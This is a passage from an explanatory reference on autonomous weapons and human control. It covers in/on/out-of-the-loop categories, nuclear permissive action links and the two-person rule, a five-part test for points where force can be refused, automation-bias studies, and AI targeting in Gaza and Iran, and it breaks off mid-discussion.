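# Meaningful Human Control, Appropriate Human Judgment and the Point at Which Force Can Be Refused

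## What a checkpoint is and where one could be placed in the use of force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross defined it similarly to a UK Parliament committee, as a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Such weapons are older than the current debate about AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Israeli Harpy drone, which arguably fits the definition and has been able to detect, attack and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s.

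Governments, armed forces and campaigners use several standards for what people must still do when a military uses autonomous weapons. Some speak of a human in, on or out of the loop. The campaign group Article 36 proposed "meaningful human control", and US policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". One practical way to tell these standards apart is to ask when someone ordered to use autonomous weapons would have a chance to refuse. A soldier with a rifle has that chance at every shot, because each one requires pulling the trigger. With an autonomous weapon, the last required human act may come well before any force is used, and the person who performs it may not know what the weapon will hit.

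In September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a US military command for unmanned and autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want it to reach initial operational capability by October 1, 2027. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomy in weapons within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the public statement of US policy. That policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to a number of news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes.

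### The stages at which a person can act

People make decisions about a weapon from the first design meeting to the last second before impact. Eight stages matter here: development and fielding, rules of engagement, planning, activation, target selection, release, abort, and renewal of the mission.

The earliest checkpoints can be placed at development and fielding. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, which means making a weapon available for operational use. The UK government has described a sequence that runs from concept through initial development, legal assessment and acceptance into service to the decision to deploy the system within a command structure. An official who refuses approval early in that sequence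 can keep a whole type of weapon out of service, but one who grants it has approved every later strike it covers, including strikes nobody had in mind at the time.

Rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when and how they may use force, can add a human step that the machine does not need. The US company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final call on whether to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that users reportedly run what could be an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one, through a mixture of system design and standard procedure. To the extent that the step rests on procedure, whoever has the authority to write operator consent into the rules can also remove it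 without affecting how well the drone works.

Planning turns a general permission into a particular mission. NATO does this in six phases, which the researcher Merel Ekelhof described at a session in Geneva, summarized in Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018). For an autonomous weapon, the important planning decisions are the limits on what it may do alone. The *Rolling Text* (2025), a draft by government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), lists limits on the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons* explains that people must control the time and area of the weapon's use to judge its likely effects, and must understand its target profile (the pattern that triggers an attack) to foresee which objects might set it off by mistake.

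Some governments would count this as enough control. The Dutch approach, sometimes called the "wider loop", holds that commanders exercise control over the weapon when they plan the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) consider this approach too permissive. They also quote a phrase from the Estonian and Finnish delegations that points to a much later moment, the final interaction between a human and a weapon before the weapon delivers force. A commander planning the attack knows the search area and the kind of target but cannot know who will be there when the weapon arrives.

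Activation is the human act that enables a weapon to select and engage targets. If the weapon is fully autonomous, nothing after activation depends on a person. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that can wait over an area until it finds something to attack). Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous. It can operate where radio control is impossible, and it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. Whoever launches a V2U on such a mission has the last chance to refuse, and must decide before the munition has selected a target.

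Target selection means identifying the individual target or specific group of targets that the weapon will engage. A person can still do this when the weapon does nearly everything else. In Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian drone attack of June 2025 on airfields deep inside Russia, operators picked the final target groups on their screens. The drones could use AI to adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and to detonate on their own.

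Release is the moment when the weapon fires or commits to its final dive. It often coincides with target selection, but not always. The 2023 directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to choose when to fire, so long as an operator has chosen the target. An operator who has second thoughts after selecting a target may therefore get no second decision before the weapon fires. Operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, stayed involved for longer, because they largely piloted it and had to give up control only at the final dive.

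Abort is different because the force is already on its way and a person has to interrupt it. US policy classes weapons that allow this as operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, meaning that an operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The operator must be attentive and have a working communications link, which may be unavailable where signals are jammed.

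Renewal is the least familiar stage. A commander can set limits on where and for how long a weapon operates, and the directive requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended limits to end it or obtain further input from an operator before continuing. For example, if a drone has thirty minutes to search one valley and is still pursuing a target when the time runs out, it must end the engagement or get an operator's input. If the limits were two days and a whole province, the same drone could continue for much longer before it had to do either. The directive does not say how tight the limits should be.

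A refusal at a later stage tends to stop less, but the person refusing tends to know more. An official who blocks a weapon's development prevents thousands of possible strikes without knowing the facts of any of them. An operator at release may be looking at the actual target but can stop only that strike. No stage is obviously the right place for a refusal, which partly explains why governments that all say they want human control can mean such different things by it.

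### How nuclear weapons make force wait for a person

A checkpoint is a stage fixed in advance at which force cannot go ahead unless an identified person authorizes it. A person's presence does not by itself make any of these stages a checkpoint. The clearest existing examples of checkpoints come from nuclear weapons.

A permissive action link is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, defines it as a device in or attached to a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The earliest locks on nuclear weapons were mechanical combination locks, which coded links began to replace in the early 1960s, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive. A government description reproduced by The President and the Bomb, a website on presidential control of nuclear weapons, lists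 one link that accepted a single four-digit code, and describes the lock as making access to the weapon "dependent upon code possession".

The principle works only if the people beside the weapon do not already have the code. Long-range missiles and bombers have a related arrangement. After the President authorizes use, an emergency message carries a code to the crew from outside. The crew of a land-based missile cannot launch without that code, and a bomber crew needs one to operate the circuit that prepares its weapons for arming. Until the message arrives, the crew cannot fire, even if they have a working weapon and a target and strongly want to.

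Modern American warheads have another device that requires a human act, although its purpose is to prevent accidents. A switch called a stronglink blocks the electrical path to detonation until it receives one particular pattern of pulses. The pattern that signals human intent cannot be stored in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. A wrong pattern locks the switch in the safe position.

Steven Bellovin's Columbia University page on the coded locks on nuclear weapons quotes a weapons designer who compared bypassing one to taking out a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Bellovin says the locks should stop people such as terrorists with a stolen bomb, allies with their own plans, and deranged American officers. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes the locks more modestly, as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts, and the handbook adds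 that not every weapon has every control feature.

The two-person rule guards against a lone insider by requiring at least two cleared and certified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to a nuclear weapon. Each must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something incorrect or unauthorized. A second person who was only present could object without being able to stop the first, so some systems build the rule into the hardware. *Two-man rule*, from The President and the Bomb, describes missile launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the time allowed. Some coded locks similarly require two different codes at nearly the same time.

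The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024) also bars anyone with access to Sigma 14, a category of secrets that includes ways of bypassing the protections on a nuclear weapon, from serving on a two-person team that could give access to one. The military certifies people, procedures and equipment before nuclear operations begin, and inspects the units afterwards. If a unit fails, the responsible assistant secretary of defense must be told within 24 hours.

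These controls protect the President's sole authority, set out in the same instruction, to order the use of American nuclear weapons. They stop a colonel from acting without the President, but they do not give the colonel a way to block the President's order.

### A five-part test

The nuclear examples suggest a test that can be applied to any standard for autonomous weapons. The test is this reference's own yardstick. It comes from no treaty or directive, and no government has promised to meet it. A stage in the use of force is a checkpoint if it meets five conditions:

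1. The stage is fixed in advance.
2. No force follows without a human act.
3. The person who must act is identified by role, and nobody can bypass that person.
4. That person has the time and the information to refuse.
5. An outsider can verify that the step took place.

The first two conditions come from the coded lock. Everyone involved knows beforehand that the code must be entered before the weapon can be armed, and the weapon stays inert if nobody enters it. People can therefore refuse just by doing nothing, which takes much less courage and coordination than stopping a process already under way.

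The third condition combines the lock with the two-person rule. It requires a role rather than a particular individual, so a commander might relieve an officer who refuses and put the same question to a successor. The condition requires only that the commander cannot skip the question by doing the job alone or letting software answer it.

The nuclear model is weakest on time and information. The two-person rule requires both people to understand the task, so that either can catch a wrong procedure. But someone who can recognize a valid code may still be unable to tell whether the order behind it is lawful or wise. Adequate time and information matter more for autonomous weapons, because an operator may face many requests in quick succession, each with a few seconds of video. If the operator presses "approve" without being able to judge the target, the second condition would still be met,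 because a person has technically authorized the force.

The last condition requires evidence that does not depend on the word of the people who carried out the strike. Nuclear inspectors check that units follow the required procedures. For an autonomous weapon, the equivalent might be a tamper-resistant log recording who authorized an engagement, when, and what they could see. An "outsider" here means someone outside the chain of command that gave the order, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, and not necessarily the public.

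### What a checkpoint is not

Several other arrangements put a human near the use of force and are easy to confuse with a checkpoint.

A veto is a power to stop force that will otherwise go ahead. For example, a ship's automatic gun might fire at incoming missiles unless an operator presses a stop button. If the operator has fallen asleep, the gun still fires, whereas a checkpoint would prevent it from firing until the operator acted. A veto may well be the better choice for a ship under missile attack, since waiting for a slow human could sink the ship, but it offers much weaker protection to anyone who hopes that a reluctant crew will hold back.

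A design requirement specifies what a weapon must make possible. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require autonomous weapons to allow for human supervision and include methods for intervention or termination. A stop button would satisfy the second requirement even if nobody was monitoring the weapon.

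The law of war forbids commanders from aiming attacks at civilians, and the 2023 directive requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates these weapons to comply with that law. These legal duties give an officer grounds, and sometimes an obligation, to refuse an order, but they do not prevent the weapon from firing while the officer decides.

Responsibility after the fact determines who must answer for a strike. The Senate text would require weapons to keep records of their target-selection data and logic, and it would create a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If a drone destroyed the wrong convoy, such records could help investigators work out what went wrong and who had approved the mission. The prospect of an investigation might make the next commander more careful, but an investigation after the strike cannot protect the people in the convoy.

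The same equipment can serve more than one of these purposes. A log of approvals helps to assign blame, and an outsider would also need it to confirm that a checkpoint worked. But requiring approval creates a checkpoint only if the weapon cannot fire without it.

Most standards for autonomous weapons aim at compliance with the law of war, so a standard can fail the five-part test and still serve its purpose. The CCW draft ties human judgment and control to the principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. Roughly, these require forces to separate military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and to take feasible care beforehand. A commander could satisfy all three by planning well and setting narrow limits, without anyone later having to consent to the use of force.

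The US directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. An attack that hits exactly the people its commander chose does not count as unintended, even if the commander had no right to choose them. The locks in the nuclear rules are meant to prevent a different danger, "deliberate unauthorized use", in which a person with access to the weapon means to set it off.

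## Humans in, on and out of the loop

Officials and campaigners often describe the human role in a weapon by placing a person in, on or out of "the loop", the repeating process in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. A widely used set of definitions comes from Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. It divides robotic weapons into three categories:

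- **Human in the loop:** the weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the weapon selects and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can override it.
- **Human out of the loop:** the weapon can select and attack targets with no human input at all.

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, includes the same typology.

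The vocabulary is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which distinguished closed-loop control systems without a human from systems that contained one. A thermostat is a closed loop without a human because it measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. Engineers also developed the idea of supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, examined how an operator's control over remote undersea vehicles varies with the degree of automation.

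Military officials later used the same words to explain policy. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then responsible for North American air defense, told senators that the United States had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to make decisions fast enough.

The three positions roughly match the US categories. A semi-autonomous weapon has a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon has a human on the loop. But as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out, the US term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, so the term alone does not show whether an operator can still stop the weapon.

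### What happens if nobody answers

When a human is in the loop, a sensor finds a possible target, but the weapon fires only after an operator gives a command. The SGR-1, a stationary robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010, worked this way in its normal mode. It detected people by heat and motion and alerted a command center, where soldiers could speak to the person and decide whether to fire the robot's machine gun or grenade launcher. The robot did not fire if the soldiers were asleep, busy or unwilling to give the command.

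If the radio link fails before the operator gives the command, an in-the-loop weapon has no permission to attack. But the attack may continue if the link fails afterwards. Just Security notes that early versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing their data connection, and the operator could not call off the attack.

A human on the loop can only veto an attack, so it proceeds unless the human intervenes. The definition leaves open what happens if the communications link fails. Engineers could build the weapon to continue, which would put the human out of the loop as soon as the signal was lost. They could also build it to stop whenever it no longer receives a regular signal from the operator's station. The attack would then still proceed if the operator said nothing, but not if the radio failed. However, an enemy could disable such a weapon by jamming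 the signal.

Existing defensive weapons mostly avoid this problem because their crews are on the same ship, vehicle or base. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) explain in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that these crews can reach the hardware and switch it off by hand if communications or software fail. A supervisor hundreds of kilometers from a drone cannot do this. Even a crew beside the weapon may be too slow to prevent a mistaken engagement, and may only be able to prevent the next one.

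When a human is out of the loop, activating the weapon is the last human act, so nobody has to interpret an operator's later silence, and losing the communications link makes no difference. This is a large part of why such weapons appeal to armed forces that expect jamming.

A missing data link does not prove that the human was out of the loop. A 2021 UN report described the possible use of Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya to attack convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, which the manufacturer disputes. Whether the human was out of the loop depends on whether someone had selected those targets before the drones lost contact or flew without it.

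### Five targets in twenty seconds

A simple calculation shows how much depends on what silence means. Suppose a system announces its targets W seconds before it is due to fire, one operator needs R seconds to judge each target, and k targets appear at once. The operator can judge all of them in time only if

k × R ≤ W.

Suppose an operator has 20 seconds to judge five targets and needs 8 seconds for each. Judging all five would take 40 seconds, so when time runs out, the operator has judged two and is halfway through the third.

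If the human is in the loop, the system holds fire on the three remaining targets, and the operator can finish at 40 seconds if they are still there. If the human is on the loop, the system attacks all three at 20 seconds, along with either of the other two that the operator did not veto.

If one of the three is a passenger plane, waiting saves everyone on board. If all five are missiles that will hit the operator's ship after 25 seconds, a veto is safer.

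Adding operators helps, but many may be needed. Each can judge two targets in 20 seconds, so judging a hundred in that time would require fifty operators. By contrast, Human Rights Watch describes tests in 2012 in which one operator commanded a swarm of drones with a laptop and a military radio. Many experts doubted that one person could effectively oversee dozens or hundreds of aircraft, and the organization concluded that the human overseeing such a swarm could in practice be out of the loop.

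The calculation also helps clarify what "in practice" means. Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if supervision is too limited to be effective, but its definition gives no threshold. One minimum could be that W is at least as large as R, since otherwise the operator cannot finish judging even one target. The American C-RAM, a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, appears to fall short of this minimum, because Peter W. Singer, an expert on robotic warfare, wrote that its operator has only half a second to override it.

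The pressure may be growing. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports on a September hearing in Washington at which critics raised this concern. In the example, AI can increase k or reduce W while R stays about the same. The operator could reduce R by looking less carefully. At four seconds each, all five targets would fit into the 20 seconds, but four seconds may not be enough to judge a target.

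Someone who objects to the whole operation does not need to study each target before refusing. In the loop, that person can prevent all five attacks by doing nothing, whereas on the loop they must veto all five within 20 seconds, and anyone watching will see them do it.

### Ship guns, radar hunters and homing missiles

Weapons do not always stay in one category. The US Navy has used the Phalanx, an automatic gun that protects ships at close range, since 1980. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that a person normally controls it directly, but the operator can switch it to an automatic mode when there are more incoming threats than a human can track and engage. The gun can then keep firing without further commands. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomous weapons, counts turning on the automatic mode as an exercise of human judgment. It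 is, but the operator judges whether the ship is in enough danger to justify automatic fire and does not choose each target.

So whether a human is in the loop depends on which mode the Phalanx is in. The same may be true of many other defensive weapons. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defenses with a supervised automatic mode, such as the American Aegis and Patriot systems. These weapons generally target missiles, rockets and aircraft, not people.

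Accounts conflict on whether the C-RAM needs human approval to fire. According to a US Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, and a former operator quoted by DiNapoli recalled pressing a button that authorized the weapon to track and destroy the incoming projectile. Both descriptions seem to put the human in the loop. Singer described a veto, which would put the human on the loop. The accounts may concern different modes or versions. To settle the question, one would need to know whether the gun fires when nobody touches the button.

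Time pressure alone does not determine whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. According to Human Rights Watch's 2012 account, Israel's Iron Dome recommended a response to an incoming rocket, and the operator had to decide almost instantly whether to give the command to fire. The operator had about as little time as with the C-RAM, but freezing would have let the rocket through.

The Israeli Harpy is a clearer case of a human out of the loop. Whoever launches it knows that it will look for enemy radars in a certain area, but not which radar it will find. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The Harpy can fly 500 kilometers at up to 185 kilometers per hour, so it can search for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometers and a top speed of over 1,200 kilometers per hour, so it stays in the air for about four and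 a half minutes. Scharre and Horowitz classify the HARM as having a human in the loop because it is useless unless someone fires it at a particular radar.

Others draw the boundaries differently. In 2012, Human Rights Watch listed the Harpy among weapons that still kept a human in or on the loop, although under its own definitions the human seems to be out of the loop. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article on the law of war, argues that the usual broad definition of autonomous weapons would include anti-radiation missiles such as the HARM.

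Fire-and-forget missiles cause the same difficulty. A pilot who fires one at an aircraft beyond visual range relies on radar data and may never see the target. Some of these missiles fly to a certain point before turning on their own sensors to search for a target, and the pilot cannot call them back. Scharre and Horowitz still place the human in the loop, because the pilot has chosen particular aircraft and fires so that the missile should find only those. If the pilot fired the same missile toward an area where enemy aircraft might be, nobody would have chosen the target. Whether the human is in the loop therefore depends on how the pilot uses the missile as well as on how it works.

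Horowitz blurs this distinction in a later article, which describes a hypothetical missile that uses computer vision to find a target where communications are jammed. Horowitz treats launching it as much like launching today's AIM-120 air-to-air missile, except that the new missile has a smarter sensor. Under the 2015 definitions, the comparison holds only if the pilot has already chosen the aircraft to attack.

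### Which loop?

These disagreements illustrate the main objection to loop language, which is that whether a person is in, on or out of the loop depends on which task the speaker has in mind. Scharre and Horowitz argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task it performs. They point out that a land mine and a toaster both leave humans out of the loop once activated.

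Whether a person is in, on or out of the loop also depends on how broadly the loop is defined. DiNapoli gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop for the task of driving the car, but only on the loop for the narrower task of keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

The military equivalent is a pilot who gives general orders to an uncrewed "wingman" aircraft. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a human who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop. But James Baker argues in *The Centaur's Dilemma* that a human is always in the loop, because someone writes the initial code and chooses to deploy the machine. Joseph Chapa, whom DiNapoli also cites, goes further, arguing that a single imaginary drone swarm could fit all three categories.

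Because "in the loop" can mean different things, officials can use it to reassure people without promising much. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* observes that it could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or merely programming a weapon for a mission. The Pentagon says in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under its directive, a human operator has "always been in the loop", although Horowitz notes that the directive does not require this. The statement could be accurate if "the loop" includes a commander approving a whole mission. Horowitz calls this the operational level, as opposed to the tactical level of a particular weapon, and recommends that the Pentagon talk about human responsibility instead of loops.

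CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the upstream software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as part of an autonomous weapon. A drone operator might have to approve every shot but be working through a list of targets that software compiled.

One response is to use finer categories. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) adapts five levels from research on supervisory control. The middle column below adds what happens if nobody responds.

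| Level of control | If nobody responds | Sharkey's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | No attack | Ideal |
| 2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Acceptable if the person truly deliberates |
| 3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it | No attack | Unacceptable |
| 4. A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Attack | Unacceptable |
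| 5. A program selects a target and attacks without a person | Attack | Unacceptable |

Sharkey's levels separate arrangements that all count as having a human in the loop. Someone who studies an area and picks a target does much more than someone who approves a computer's suggestion. Sharkey rejects mere approval (level 3) because people tend to trust such suggestions even when they are wrong. He also rejects level 4, where the attack goes ahead unless a person vetoes it in time. The difference between these two levels is large for someone who wants to refuse an order, because doing nothing prevents the attack at level 3 but allows it at level 4.

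Dividing human control into finer levels still leaves the question of which level each weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest answering it with "if-then" rules based on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it will perform its tasks. One rule might let a ship's gun that shoots only at missiles over open sea select its own targets, subject to a human veto, while another might require a person to choose every target for a drone searching a town.

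A defender of the simpler categories can also answer the objection by naming the task, as Scharre and Horowitz do when they speak of a human in the loop "for selecting and engaging specific targets". A programmer or distant commander then doesn't count as in the loop merely because they made an earlier decision. Naming the task also resolves the cruise control case, because the speaker has to say whether the task is steering or keeping a distance.

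The same addition helps with DiNapoli's complaint that loop language does not distinguish an operator who is awake from one who is asleep. The complaint is fair for "on the loop", where the weapon attacks whether or not the operator is awake, but less fair for "in the loop" as Human Rights Watch defines it, because a sleeping operator cannot give the required command. DiNapoli is still right that "in the loop" does not require a waking operator to understand the target. Article 36 made the same point about people who press a button whenever a light comes on.

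Naming the task does not settle every case. An article in Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones hunt them down one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the targets a person chose or have begun to choose their own.

### Applying the five-part test

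A human in the loop provides a checkpoint before each engagement only if "the loop" means selecting the target or releasing the weapon. A human on the loop does not provide one, because the weapon can use force without a human act. With a human out of the loop, activating the weapon can be a checkpoint for the mission as a whole, but not for each engagement. If "in the loop" is defined broadly enough to include ordering the launch of a mission, it may offer no more protection than "out of the loop".

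Being in the loop does not by itself satisfy the third condition. Human Rights Watch's definition requires a human command but does not specify who must give it or rule out someone else changing the mode. The magazine of an engineering association reported that the South Korean sentry robot also had an automatic mode in which it could fire without a human command. If a commander could turn that mode on, a soldier's refusal to fire would stop the robot only until the commander did so.

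Requiring a human command matters most when the danger comes from the people giving the orders. *Losing Humanity* mainly concerns the law of war, but it also warns that dictators could use fully autonomous weapons against their own people without fear that troops would turn on them. The requirement would restore some of that fear, provided the dictator could not remove it with a switch or a software update.

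The fourth condition depends on W, R and k. An operator in the loop can in principle take as long as necessary, because the weapon will not fire until the operator acts. But the definition does not guarantee that the target will remain available or that a superior will tolerate the delay. It also does not require the operator to have enough information to judge the target.

It also does not require any record for outsiders to check. Without one, someone examining a wrecked truck could not tell whether an operator had approved the shot or the weapon had fired in automatic mode.

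## Whether approval under time pressure is a real chance to refuse

When a weapon needs a person's approval to fire, that person has a chance to refuse but may defer to the machine instead. Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on automated systems more than their reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that software has labeled a missile launcher. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. People can also show the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, and reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

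An approver who accepts nearly everything the system recommends because of automation bias adds little more than a delay. Time pressure could make such acceptance more likely. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a paper on public attitudes to military AI, it may make human oversight "more formal than meaningful in practice".

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to advice in a military task. Participants had to decide whether an airplane belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. After five untimed practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten test rounds to identify a partly hidden airplane. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their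 own. The researchers randomized whether this adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether its recommendation was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received a recommendation, and did so more often when the task was harder. After advice from an AI, people who had failed every practice round changed their answers over 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores.

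Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. Holding other factors constant, the chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn argue that people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, while those who know more have learned its limits. But switching was not always a mistake, because about half of the recommendations were correct.

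In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the airplane against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

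The cadets also responded more sensibly than the public sample to information about the adviser. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to how often the public sample switched.

These results suggest that training helps, but they do not prove it. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and decision-making, but it also selects them, and only 45% of the invited cadets completed the survey. The public sample had taken the survey three years earlier. That sample got only 52% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, compared with 77% for the cadets, so many of its members may have had little confidence in their answers to begin with.

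Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make excessive distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so participants would have had to reject roughly nine in ten of the correct ones. The analysis probably covered every easier round with AI advice, which for the public would be about 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560 rounds, close to the 1,592 in the analysis. In many of these rounds, the participant must have already given the right answer and the AI agreed, so keeping that answer was not a rejection of the advice.

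Changes to the software may help too. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs get people to think critically about a system's output and verify it independently. Explanations from the system can backfire, especially with people who know little about AI. The software could require approvers to record their own judgment before they see its recommendation. The airplane experiments did this, so they may underestimate how much people defer when the recommendation comes first.

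More accurate software doesn't solve the problem and may worsen it. A review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to examine the next one closely.

### Patriot batteries and the Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated systems that track aircraft and missiles and tell friends from enemies. They also blame the crews' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A crew member who doubted the machine would have had to depart from normal procedure when hesitating could let a real missile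 through.

The crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. Training people simply to distrust machines could therefore also lead to deaths.

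### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

The best-known figure for how long approval takes is one source's report of about 20 seconds per target in Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender, an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without having to check thoroughly why the system had chosen each person. The source who gave the 20-second figure called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported using the time before authorizing a bombing mainly to confirm that the target was male.

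+972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* adds that intelligence officers approved strikes this quickly even though they knew that Lavender misidentified some targets. Lavender ranked people by how likely they were to belong to a militant group, but humans authorized the strikes, so the article says it is not an autonomous weapon.

The Israeli military disputes this picture. In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the definitions in international law, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*. It called information systems "merely tools for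 analysts", The Washington Times (2024) reported.

Both accounts could be partly true, because the military described what analysts must do and the source described what officers did. But Kahn and colleagues believe the early reports of decisions made within seconds were probably wrong. They cite later Washington Post reporting to argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, commanders made an important part of the judgment when they set that level, before any officer looked at a particular name. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the claims without access to the Israeli systems.

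If the 20-second figure is right, the bigger problem may be that officers used the time to confirm that the target was male, which is very weak evidence that he was a militant. Participants in the airplane experiments had 10 seconds or less, but in the easier rounds they had a guide to the features that settled the answer. To refuse strikes on civilians, an officer would have needed other evidence, such as the intelligence behind Lavender's rating.

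### One target every 86 seconds

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it went to war with Iran in 2026. Its main targeting software, the Maven Smart System, runs on a Palantir platform and grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon initiative that began in 2017 (CSIS, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*). Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and staff can use it to plan strikes by clicking and dragging. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that US officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

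With Maven's help, the joint US-Israeli campaign struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, as O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average interval was at most

86,400 / 1,000 ≈ 86 seconds per target.

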